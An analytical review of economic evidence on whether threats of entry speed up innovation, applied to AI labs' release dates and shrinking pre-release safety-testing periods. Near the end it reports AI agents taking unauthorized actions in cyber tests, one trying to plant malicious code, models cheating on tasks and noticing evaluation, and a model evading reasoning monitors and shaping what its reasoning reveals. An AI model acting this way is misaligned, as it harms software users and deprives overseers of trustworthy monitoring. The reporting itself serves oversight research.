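Economists can seldom observe a threat of entry, because a potential entrant that stays out leaves no record. The most useful studies come from markets where visible signs, such as a city's electric utility or a provider in the next town, let researchers identify which firms had reason to expect an entrant.

### Cable companies and city-owned rivals

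From the late 1990s to the mid-2000s, American cable television companies spent billions of dollars upgrading their networks to carry signals in both directions, which internet access requires. Some cities owned an electric utility and could plausibly build a cable network too. In *Entry Deterrence and New Technology Deployment in Cable Tv Markets*, Seamans found that cable companies upgraded 20% faster in those cities than elsewhere.

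Cities with their own utilities may be unusual in other ways, so this comparison alone would be weak evidence. But Seamans also found that the difference disappeared once a state passed a law restricting cities from building and running cable systems. After that, the cities still had their utilities but were much less of an entry threat.

The published article, *Fighting City Hall* (2012), covers more than 3,000 cable systems and also reports that those that upgraded early under threat were then slower to launch the products the upgrade made possible. This resembles the earlier case of a threatened leader that wins an invention and then shelves it. An AI lab under threat might likewise buy chips and train models early without releasing them early.

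The cable companies also reacted more strongly to the threat of a city-owned network than to the threat of a private one. Seamans attributes this to the different aims of public and private firms. If that is right, a state-backed AI lab that did not need to make a profit might put more pressure on a leading lab to speed up than a start-up with the same technology would.

This study comes closest of those here to testing a pure threat of entry, and it supports Gilbert and Newbery's idea of preemption. However, the cable companies were installing existing equipment, so a company that paid for the upgrade was sure to get it. The result is weaker evidence about research that may fail.

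### Waiting for a first broadband provider

Broadband providers responded to the threat of entry in the opposite way. Wilson, Xiao and Orazem (2021), in *Entry threat, entry delay, and Internet speed*, studied when each American zip code got its first provider. They counted a zip code as threatened if a neighbouring one had additional providers, which could extend their networks across the boundary. The first provider arrived two years later on average in threatened zip codes. Firms seem to have put off entering because they expected competitors to follow.

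A 2018 draft by Wilson and colleagues put the delay at three years. It reports that the share of zip codes with at least one provider rose from 58% to 93% between 1999 and 2007. A threatened zip code was 25% less likely to get a provider in the short run but 9% more likely in the long run, which suggests that the neighbouring firms were a real threat. Each year of delay was associated with download speeds about 11% lower in 2013, probably because places that started late took longer to become competitive.

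Neighbouring places tend to be alike, so it is hard to separate the threat of entry from local conditions. Wilson and colleagues therefore predicted the threat from the characteristics of places two zip codes away. Those characteristics should affect providers in the adjacent zip code without directly affecting a firm's decision about the zip code being studied. The data are also limited because they do not identify firms, distinguish cable from telephone companies, or include the smallest providers.

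The bigger problem with applying this evidence to AI labs is that the threatened firm is not yet a leader. It has no broadband customers in the zip code, so a newcomer can't take any from it while it waits. A leading AI lab that waited would lose customers it already has.

Wilson and colleagues read earlier studies of entry threats as showing that a firm's response depends on whether it can keep the newcomer out. If it can't, it behaves as though the newcomer had already arrived. They cite Wen and Zhu, who found that Android developers facing possible competition from Google innovated less on the threatened apps, raised the prices of those apps and moved their effort to others. Wilson and colleagues also cite Ellison and Ellison, who argue from evidence on pharmaceuticals that firms won't invest to deter entry into the most attractive markets, because newcomers will enter those anyway. Frontier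 AI is among the most attractive markets, so this argument is a reason to doubt that AI labs would invest to keep newcomers out.

### German leaders that feel threatened

In Etro's model, a leader that commits first does more research than any other firm when entry is free. *Endogenous Market Structures and Innovation by Leaders* (Czarnitzki, Etro and Kraft, 2014) tests this prediction with a 2005 survey of 1,857 German manufacturers. Each firm rated, on a four-point scale, how much new competitors threatened its market position. The paper counts as leaders the 149 firms that considered themselves larger than their main competitors.

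The table shows the share of sales that an otherwise average firm would spend on research. Three of the figures come from the paper, and the one for leaders under no threat is calculated from the paper's coefficients.

| Type of firm | No threat of entry | Strong threat of entry |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0.78% | 0.78% |
| Other firm | 0.81% | 0.42% |

Under a strong threat of entry, leaders spend nearly twice as large a share of sales on research as other firms do. Czarnitzki and colleagues take this as support for Etro's model. But in their data, the leaders are ahead only because other firms spend less when they feel threatened. Leaders spend the same with or without a threat. In a simpler version of the estimate, threatened leaders even spend less than secure ones, although the researchers' own tests reject that version's assumptions.

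The sample has too few leaders to rule out a modest effect in either direction. The survey also covers only firms already in the market, so it compares leaders with smaller established firms and leaves out newcomers. And unlike Etro's leader, a firm that is larger than its competitors can't necessarily commit first.

Cause and effect might also run the other way, since a firm that neglects research has good reason to fear newcomers. Czarnitzki and colleagues tested for this using industry-wide measures of the cost of entry, which a single firm's research should not affect, and found no sign of reverse causation.

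### Hard disks and the replacement effect

Makers of hard disk drives repeatedly had to decide whether to replace their own product with a smaller one. The working paper *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2013) looks at four such transitions. Only about half of the established firms ever made the next generation of drives, and those that did started about two years after the newcomers.

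Igami built a model of the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998 to separate the effects of replacement, preemption and differences in the cost of innovating. Igami used sales and prices to estimate how readily customers swapped one size for the other, and so how much old profit a new drive would displace. Igami then estimated the innovation costs that best explained when firms entered, switched or left. The model could then be used to simulate how the industry would have developed if firms had ignored one of the three forces.

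In the published version (2017), Igami concludes that the replacement effect explains at least 57% of the innovation gap between established firms and newcomers. The established firms lagged even though they could innovate more cheaply and had strong reasons to preempt. This fits Reinganum's account, in which a threat speeds up the leader but the leader still lags its challengers. In the working paper, a simulated ban on foreign drives, which would have shielded firms from some competitors, also reduced innovation.

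These numbers depend on the model. Nobody observed a disk maker that ignored the profits from its old products, and the estimated costs are the values that make the firms' actual behaviour look sensible. The model assumes that firms are far-sighted, so if managers were simply slow to notice that the market was changing, their delay would be counted as the effect of something else.

Henderson (1993), in *Underinvestment and Incompetence as Responses to Radical Innovation*, studied makers of the machines that print circuits onto chips. She found that established firms invested more than newcomers in small improvements, as the theory of preemption predicts, but that their research was much less productive than newcomers' when they attempted radical innovations. Henderson warns that tests of economic incentives can mislead if they leave out such differences in competence.

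Igami and Henderson may disagree about established firms' abilities because their industries changed in different ways. Disk makers largely agreed on which sizes would come next, so the hard part was manufacturing, where experience helps. The AI equivalent would be scaling up a familiar training method. If a newcomer used a different method, the situation would be closer to Henderson's case, and the leader could fall behind however much it spent.

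### Would Intel have been slower without AMD?

In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, Goettler and Gordon (2011) studied the market for personal computer processors from 1993 to 2004, when Intel and its smaller rival AMD sold 95% of them. Quarterly data on prices, sales, research spending and processor speed let them measure innovation directly instead of counting patents. Like Igami, they fitted a model to the industry and then used it to simulate a different history, in this case one without AMD.

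Without AMD, Intel would have innovated 4.2% faster. Performance doubled about every 21 months in the data, and would have doubled about every 20 months if Intel had had no competitor. Customers would still have been worse off by $12 billion a year, because prices would have been 50% higher.

The monopolist innovates faster because processors last for years. In 2004, 82% of computer purchases were replacements. Intel's new processors therefore competed with its old ones, and owners would buy again only if the new ones were clearly better. Without AMD, Intel would also have earned more from each of those sales. Goettler and Gordon find that the result reverses if enough new buyers arrive, since the firm then depends less on selling replacements.

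It also reverses if customers care more about quality and less about price. Imitation has a less regular effect. Two firms innovate faster than a monopolist when the follower can learn a moderate amount from the leader, but slower when it can learn nothing or a great deal. With no imitation the follower eventually gives up, and with too much the leader gains little from its own advances.

AI labs charge for use, so last year's customers do not own an old model they could keep using instead of paying for the new one. The AI market is also gaining buyers quickly. Both differences suggest that rivalry should speed up an AI leader more than it did Intel, though easy imitation may suggest the opposite. Goettler and Gordon removed a rival that already had products on sale, so they tested the effect of competition more than the threat of entry.

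### Why the findings differ

Some of the studies' findings conflict only because the studies address different questions. The disk makers Igami studied had strong reasons to hurry but still trailed the newcomers, while the German leaders stayed ahead of other firms without speeding up at all. The two industries therefore differ in whether leaders innovate more than other firms.

The cable and broadband studies conflict on whether a threat brings an investment forward. Part of the explanation is probably how well the investment protected the company that made it. A city has less reason to build a network if the local cable company already has a modern one. A first broadband provider had no such protection from nearby profit-seeking firms, and since 1996 American law had required established telephone companies to lease their lines to competitors. The cable company also had customers to lose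 if it did nothing. AI labs have customers to lose too, but like the first broadband provider, they are unable to keep competitors out.

The effect of entry also depends on how close a firm is to the best available technology. Aghion, Blundell and colleagues (2009), in *The Effects of Entry on Incumbent Innovation and Productivity*, studied British manufacturers in the late 1980s and early 1990s. When foreign companies opened new plants in an industry that was technologically advanced by international standards, the established firms later patented more and raised their productivity faster. Established firms in lagging industries did not. Aghion and colleagues propose that a firm near the frontier can survive entry by innovating, whereas a firm far behind would lose to the newcomer anyway and so has less reason to try.

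Foreign firms may choose to enter industries that are already improving, which would produce the same pattern even if entry had no effect. Aghion, Blundell and colleagues addressed this by using policy changes, such as the creation of the European single market, that made entry easier for reasons unrelated to any one firm's research. They still measured actual entry, which captures the threat of entry only indirectly, and they studied established firms in general rather than leaders.

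Applied to AI, this study gives more support than the broadband study to the view that threats cause haste. The leading labs are by definition at the frontier, so they should respond to entry by innovating more. The same threat might lead a lab two years behind to give up on frontier models.

### Speed against quality

Hardly any of this evidence concerns the care firms take before release. The best study of such care comes from science. *Race to the Bottom* (2025), by the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, examines how competition to publish first affects work on the three-dimensional structures of proteins. Biologists deposit these structures in a public database, which records when the team collected its data and includes standard measures of how well the finished structure fits the data. Few other fields have an objective score for the quality of each piece of work.

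Hill and Stein estimated how much attention each structure would attract, using only what scientists knew about the protein beforehand. Structures with higher estimates drew more competing teams, which finished sooner and produced lower-quality results.

Hill and Stein tested whether work on promising proteins was of lower quality because those proteins are harder to study. They looked at large publicly funded projects whose scientists had less to gain from publishing first, and found a much smaller drop in quality there. That makes haste the likelier explanation, although these projects also differed from ordinary laboratories in their equipment and organization.

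This is the same trade-off as in the stopping rule for testing. The teams in the study were rivals working on the same problem at the same time, so they were more like three evenly matched AI labs than a leader facing a newcomer. But a poor protein structure mostly harms other scientists who rely on it, and somebody can later improve it. The study shows that people cut quality when being first matters, but not how far they would go if an error could be disastrous.

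Studies of airlines offer limited evidence on the threat of entry in particular. Wilson and colleagues cite a study by Prince and Simon in which established airlines became less punctual when the low-cost carrier Southwest threatened to enter their routes. Prince and Simon suggest that the airlines were trying to differ from a competitor known for good performance, so the decline may not have come from haste. In another study that Wilson and colleagues cite, airlines responded to the same threat by cutting fares sharply, so a leader can respond to a newcomer without innovating.

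### A race in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, July 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of online participants played companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved the company one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

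Unsafe choices created a risk that the winner would suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The risk was proportional to the share of unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The table shows a player's expected points over a race of average length (nine rounds) if each player makes the same choice every time.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Only this player unsafe | Only the rival unsafe | Both always unsafe |
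|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, being unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, a player who must stick to one choice does best by matching the rival. But players could also switch between safe and unsafe choices, and one unsafe choice in nine rounds beats a rival that is always safe. With a maximum of 90%, that one choice carries a risk of only 10%, so it is worth about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying safe.

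Before running the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a player's taste for gambling, measured in a separate task, to predict unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players in both groups chose the unsafe option about 56% of the time. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, and those players chose the unsafe option 64% of the time. The small penalty for an occasional unsafe choice may explain why raising the maximum from 60% to 90% made little difference.

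The findings about rivalry come from an exploratory analysis that the researchers ran after these predictions had failed. It covers 2,888 choices by 338 participants from the second round onwards. In the fullest version of the analysis, if a player's own last choice was safe, a rival's unsafe choice in the previous round multiplies the odds that the player chooses unsafely by about 1.8 (a coefficient of 0.607), enough to raise a 50% chance to 65%. If the player's own last choice was unsafe, the estimated increase is larger, from 50% to 73%.

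The coefficient for being ahead is −0.296 per step, but only when both players have just chosen the safe option. Adding the coefficients for other combinations gives the following results.

| Choices in the previous round | Coefficient for each step ahead | A 50% chance of an unsafe choice becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | −0.296 | 43% |
| Only the rival unsafe | −0.078 | 48% |
| Only this player unsafe | +0.170 | 54% |
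| Both unsafe | +0.205 | 55% |

In a race that has been careful so far, the leader tends to stay careful, and the follower is more tempted to take a risk. Once a player has started choosing the unsafe option, being ahead is no longer associated with more caution and may be associated with less. A simpler analysis that ignores how position and earlier choices interact shows no clear reduction in unsafe choices among players who are ahead. The paper's title therefore overstates what the data show.

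The effect of the rival's choice is the more robust finding, but it also weakens in a regression that the researchers had planned in advance, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout. There, the coefficient for a rival's unsafe choice falls to 0.282 and the coefficient for being ahead is −0.286. Neither quite reaches the usual standard of statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs whose races had turned reckless early on.

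Since every participant had a rival, the experiment can't show whether people take more risks in a race than they would alone. The results suggest that how a rival behaves matters at least as much as how close it is. A lab that saw its rivals testing carefully might feel less need to hurry, even if they were level with it. This is consistent with Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which restraint lasts only while each firm expects it of the other.

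### What carries over to AI

None of these industries faced a danger like the one in the catastrophe models. A badly timed cable upgrade or a slow processor costs the company money and leaves competitors unharmed or better off. In the experiment, setbacks affected only players who had won or tied, in proportion to their own unsafe choices, so a player who stayed safe and lost kept their earnings. A shared catastrophe would harm careful labs too, so the experiment may understate the temptation to follow a reckless rival. But people who would risk £2 for a better chance of winning might behave differently if lives were at stake.

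AI also moves much faster than most of these industries did. A disk maker could keep selling old drives for years, so the replacement effect probably held it back much more than it holds back an AI lab. Waiting two years, as the broadband providers did, would leave a frontier lab far behind. This speed makes AI labs' behaviour harder to study with methods like these. Annual research budgets, for example, would not show that a lab had cut its testing from eight weeks to four.

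The biggest limit on the comparison with AI may be the number of firms. The clearest evidence that a threat of entry speeds up a leader comes from cable companies. Each was the established firm in its own area, so it would have kept the benefit of deterring a city from entering. Three evenly matched AI labs would have to share that benefit, and they already compete with each other. Igami's *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* is another study of hard disks, covering the industry as it shrank from a dozen firms to three between 1996 and 2016. It found a plateau-shaped relationship between competition and innovation. If AI is similar, a second or third frontier lab could make a large difference to the pace of research, while a fourth would add little.

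## Release dates and testing periods at leading AI labs

Nobody can observe how fast a leading lab would have moved if its position had been secure, so outsiders can only look through the history of AI releases for behaviour that a threat of entry would produce and other pressures would not.

### Telling a threat of entry from other pressures

If the threat of entry makes a leading lab race, the lab should speed up before its challenger has anything to sell. Speeding up only after a rival's launch would be a response to existing competition. The lab should also slow down when its lead widens, as the leader does in the tug-of-war model, whereas a lab that always works at full speed would not. And it should change release dates it has already set when it learns of a challenger. Labs seldom publish their planned dates, so evidence of such changes usually comes from unnamed employees.

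Pressures other than the threat of entry can also make a lab hurry. Closely matched labs bring releases forward when an established rival such as Google launches a model, rather than when a start-up raises money. Investors may want to see a new model before they buy shares. Competing governments may push their own labs to stay ahead, although they can also delay releases by vetting them or restricting exports. A lab may also test for less time because its tools have improved. In that case, its testers should finish with few important questions open, whereas testers in a rushed lab would run out of time to answer them.

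### Google before and after ChatGPT

In 2022 Google dominated internet search and was a leader in language model research. It had announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021, but the public could try it only in a limited demonstration. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Two weeks later, CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, had told staff that Google was moving more cautiously than a start-up because wrong answers would do more damage to its reputation.

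Google soon became less cautious. The New York Times reported in December 2022 that Google's managers had declared a "code red". In January it reported that Google planned to unveil more than 20 AI products that year, had created a faster route through its ethics reviews and would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to take. Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public on 21 March 2023, less than 16 weeks after ChatGPT was released. Bloomberg later reported that one employee had called Bard worse than useless in internal messages and asked the company not to launch it.

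For 18 months Google had LaMDA, a chatbot it could have developed into a product, and the prospect that a start-up might launch one first did not prompt it to do so. It changed its plans within weeks once ChatGPT had millions of users. The replacement effect predicts both responses. Google sped up reviews and release more than research, since the first version of Bard ran on LaMDA.

OpenAI's behaviour that month is better evidence that the threat of entry matters. According to The New York Times, OpenAI's executives told staff in mid-November 2022 to release a chatbot within about two weeks, because they worried that other companies would launch one before GPT-4 was ready. They also wanted feedback from users. Anthropic did have an unreleased chatbot at the time, the first version of Claude, which it says it trained in the spring of 2022 and kept for safety research. OpenAI, which then sold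 some of the best language models available, was therefore hurrying to preempt chatbots that rivals had not yet released.

But the model OpenAI rushed to release in ChatGPT was older and less capable than GPT-4. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and kept testing and refining it until March 2023. The account of the executives' motives also comes from unnamed sources.

### One week for GPT-4o

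OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, about two months after GPT-4 lost its long-held lead in Epoch AI's index. Google and Anthropic were close behind or level. In July, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed safety testing into one week. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, three sources said that members of the safety team felt pressure to rush new tests for catastrophic risks because company leaders had already set a launch date. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

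An OpenAI spokesman conceded that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but denied that the company had cut corners, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, the document on testing and risks that accompanied the model, reports that more than 100 outside testers had access to successive versions from early March until late June. Both accounts can be true, because the outside testers had about ten weeks before the launch to look for problems in general, while OpenAI's own team had one week to test for catastrophic risk.

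Under the stopping rule, a lab bases its release date on what further testing is likely to find. Here OpenAI instead set the date first and fitted the testing into the time left. The launch came one day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests that OpenAI had an established rival in mind, but the timing is only circumstantial evidence.

### From six months to days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate new OpenAI models, citing eight people familiar with the company's testing. Testers had days for the then unreleased o3, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. One person testing models at the time called the change "reckless", as quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Another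 said that testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into testing, according to Windows Central.

OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it had tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Better tools could explain part of the reduction in testing time. But unless the tools could do the work of skilled testers, they could not have found in a few days a problem that takes those testers weeks to find.

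GPT-4 is also a high baseline for testing time, because OpenAI was still refining the model during those six months and no competitor had a comparable one on sale. By 2025 OpenAI was releasing several models a year, each a smaller advance than GPT-4 had been, so each arguably needed less testing.

Accounts differ on why OpenAI shortened its testing. The Decoder's summary names Meta, Google and xAI as the competitors OpenAI wanted to keep up with. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) emphasizes open-weight models from companies like DeepSeek, which was little known outside the industry before its R1 model appeared in January 2025. DeepSeek is the closest of these competitors to a new entrant, but it came too late to have started the trend, since the evaluator METR had only six days with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024.

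### OpenAI's "code red"

Google took the lead on many benchmarks with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then declared a "code red" and reportedly paused non-core projects and moved teams to speed up development, according to The Standard's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 after code red push*. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

GPT-5.2 is a rare case where there is evidence that a lab changed a release date. Before the launch, The Verge reported, in an article that techyes copied, that OpenAI had planned to release the model later in December but had moved it forward because of competitive pressure, probably to the 9th. It said OpenAI's dates also shift because of development problems or a shortage of servers. Some employees wanted to postpone the release to improve the model further, according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market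 After 'Code Red'*.

Kahn (2025) reports in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that GPT-5.2 was not a direct result of the code red. This need not contradict The Verge, because the code red could have changed the launch date without having caused the model. Three weeks is too short to develop a frontier model from scratch, so most of GPT-5.2 must have existed before Gemini 3 appeared. If OpenAI had originally planned to launch in late December, it launched at most about three weeks early.

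Altman then told CNBC that Gemini 3 had hurt OpenAI less than feared and that he expected to end the code red by January. OpenAI's effort seems to have risen and fallen with the competitive pressure. But that pressure came from Google, an established rival that had just moved ahead, so OpenAI was responding more as a follower than as a leader guarding against entry.

### Close launches in 2026

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 within 45 minutes of each other. Panter (2026), writing on the personal blog *Working Notes*, took this as a sign that OpenAI felt threatened. Neither company could have changed its model in 45 minutes, so the timing is evidence about announcements, not research. At most, it suggests that one lab had a finished model and was choosing when to release it.

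Anthropic and OpenAI again released models within days of each other in September. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.1, on the 1st. OpenAI promised GPT-6 Astra the same day and began releasing it on the 3rd. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, evaluated Astra before its release. AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to a Financial Times report. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* describes this as the first such case for a major model.

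Anthropic has not explained why AISI did not test Mythos 5.1 before release, but competition between states and concern about containment are both more plausible reasons than a wish to release the model a week sooner. Comparable American organizations did get access, and British officials reportedly feared that American labs were turning protectionist. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that AISI had recently recorded 19 unauthorized actions by AI agents during its cyber tests, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. In one case an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations.

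### How long outside evaluators get

Labs rarely publish how long they test their own models, but they more often disclose how long outsiders had access. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects these periods from system cards and evaluators' reports. miclchen used an AI model to search for them and then checked some of the results. The table draws mainly on that collection.

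| Model | Released | Evaluator | Time for evaluation before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | 1 week or less |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
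| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | METR | Not disclosed |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | UK AISI | Not disclosed |

Testing periods have changed unevenly. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from one week to three during 2025, while the Financial Times was reporting that testing time was being cut, and then fell to two. AISI's time with Anthropic's models fell by more than half between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The large drop since GPT-4 had already happened by September 2024.

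Most of the testing periods are far shorter than the 20 business days described as appropriate for most evaluations in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. GPT-5's came closest. METR first got access on 10 July, 20 business days before OpenAI released the model on 7 August, but METR's evaluation took only three of those four weeks.

The table also has serious gaps. Labs may be more willing to disclose some testing periods than others. Evaluators often work on an early version that differs from the one customers receive, and they may not spend the whole access period testing it. No lab in the table has published both the date its model was ready to evaluate and the release date it originally planned. Outsiders need the first date to calculate the full testing period and the second to tell whether competition shortened it.

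### Quicker or thinner?

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, by Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), explains that evaluators with three weeks or less can run existing benchmarks and try standard ways of getting round a model's safeguards. They usually cannot design new tests, build the software needed to bring out an unfamiliar model's full ability, or repeat tests that failed. They are therefore likely to find only obvious problems. A longer period causes more delay, and the lab may change the model while the evaluators are still working on the old version.

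Anthropic gave Apollo Research, a British organization that tests models for deceptive behaviour, an early version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January, 12 days before the launch. Apollo found no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it was probably being tested, so its good behaviour proved little. Better experiments would have taken significant time, and Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz concluded that even Anthropic was giving outside testers too little time, and worried that Claude models were doing much of the evaluation themselves with little human supervision.

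Better tools have made some testing quicker. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI system read through GPT-5's reasoning and found many cases of cheating. The reasoning also helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI answered a checklist about whether the results could be misleading. A week of testing with access to a model's reasoning and answers from its developer may reveal more than a month of testing through chat alone.

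Access varies between evaluators, though. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) could see the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not of GPT-5.

More access has not always produced clearer results. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR (2026) the model's unedited reasoning, a version without the usual safeguards and information about incidents inside the company. METR tried to measure how long software tasks could be, in hours of skilled human work, before the model failed half of them. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered neither figure robust. It also warned that future models might learn to hide misbehaviour from a lab's monitoring. Traditional tests before release cannot rule this out, because evaluators would need deep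 access to the lab's internal systems. Most outside evaluators have not had such access, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), and a few more weeks of testing would not make up for the lack of it.

Outside testing has thus become quicker in some respects, but it is also too limited to answer the questions evaluators now have. Apollo's experience is the best evidence, because Apollo lacked time for experiments it considered necessary, and better tools would not explain that. Nobody outside the labs can tell whether the same is true of internal testing, which probably makes up a much larger share of the total.

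### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is the strongest evidence against a general rush to release. According to the model's system card, Anthropic ran a 24-hour review to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems, then made an early version available to staff on 24 February 2026. In testing, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

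Fortune (2026) revealed the model's existence in March after a data leak. Anthropic announced the model in April but gave access only to selected organizations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's written safety policy did not require this restriction. It later gave access to about 150 more organizations.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that on 9 June Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a model similar in ability to Mythos Preview, with safeguards that limit its use for hacking and dangerous biology. The release came 15 weeks after staff started using Mythos Preview and about two months after its announcement. Anthropic has never made a version without those safeguards generally available. The latest model in the series is still available only to vetted organizations,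 according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Rivals continued to release models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April. In June, GPT-5.5 Pro was still narrowly ahead of Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index. If Anthropic had a clear lead in April, it no longer had one among publicly available models by the time it released Fable 5. But OpenAI did not consider GPT-5.5 as dangerous as Anthropic considered Mythos Preview, so OpenAI was not exploiting Anthropic's restraint by selling an equally risky product.

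If fear of a challenger normally makes a lab hurry, we would expect it to slow down when it is far ahead. Anthropic's decision to hold back its model fits this, but the jump in ability that widened its lead also made the model more dangerous, and Anthropic gave the danger as its reason. We can't tell from this case whether the lead or the danger explains the decision.

Waiting may also have hurt Anthropic less than it would have hurt other labs. Its older models were selling well, and it passed OpenAI in business customers in the month it announced Mythos Preview. It could use the new model in its own research while the restriction lasted, so waiting did not necessarily slow the development of the next model.

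According to Fortune, Anthropic released Fable 5 just over a week after it confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. The planned share sale is therefore another possible reason for the date, alongside the new safeguards and the competition from GPT-5.5. Within days of the release, in mid-June, the American government imposed export controls, and Anthropic did not restore worldwide access until about 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The model's availability during that period therefore reflected government policy, not Anthropic's haste or caution.

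### OpenAI's delays

OpenAI has also postponed releases. In July 2025, a week before OpenAI was due to publish its first open-weight model in years, Altman announced an indefinite delay for more safety tests, according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. The Chinese lab Moonshot had just released a strong open model, so competition gave OpenAI a reason to hurry. OpenAI released its model on 5 August. Open-weight models are an unusual case because the developer cannot withdraw them after release, which makes an undetected flaw more serious.

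GPT-6 Astra is a closer parallel to Mythos Preview. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it was slowing the release because the model might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. The release began 27 days later. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it used the time to strengthen protections against misuse and against unauthorized actions by the model. In a test that used tricks to obtain forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because these are two different models, the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the delay.

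OpenAI also released Astra knowing that the model could sometimes evade the systems that monitor its reasoning when testers told it to, and that it was better than its predecessor at controlling what that reasoning revealed (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). The company had not solved this problem but judged that the remaining safeguards were sufficient.

Altman had rejected the idea of keeping powerful models "to a chosen few" (Benzinga, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Says Astra AI Will Be ‘Generally Available’*, 2026). But OpenAI adopted a shorter version of Anthropic's approach and at first opened Astra's most advanced hacking abilities only to approved testers. OpenAI thus gave up almost four weeks of sales despite strong competitive pressure, and Anthropic released a new model during that time.

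### Established rivals or newcomers?

There is good evidence that competition moves release dates. OpenAI hurried ChatGPT, Google hurried Bard, and OpenAI probably brought GPT-5.2 forward. The evidence that competition keeps shortening safety tests is weaker. GPT-4o is the clearest example of a deadline cutting testing short, but some later evaluation periods were longer and others shorter, and some of the longest delays came in 2026, when the leading labs were nearly level.

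Accounts of haste and accounts of restraint are both biased. Most accounts of haste come from unnamed employees, who are more likely to contact a reporter about a rushed test than about an adequate one. The labs, which gain from appearing careful, supply most accounts of restraint. The changed dates are also weak evidence about research. OpenAI could launch ChatGPT in two weeks and GPT-5.2 in three only because it had already done most of the technical work.

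One sign suggests that leading labs work faster when competitors are close. The models that followed GPT-4 at the top of Epoch AI's index typically led for far less time than it did, and OpenAI may have felt less urgency during GPT-4's long lead. But labs have since acquired far more computing power and learned to train models by reinforcement learning, and either change could have shortened the time between leading models even if labs were trying no harder.

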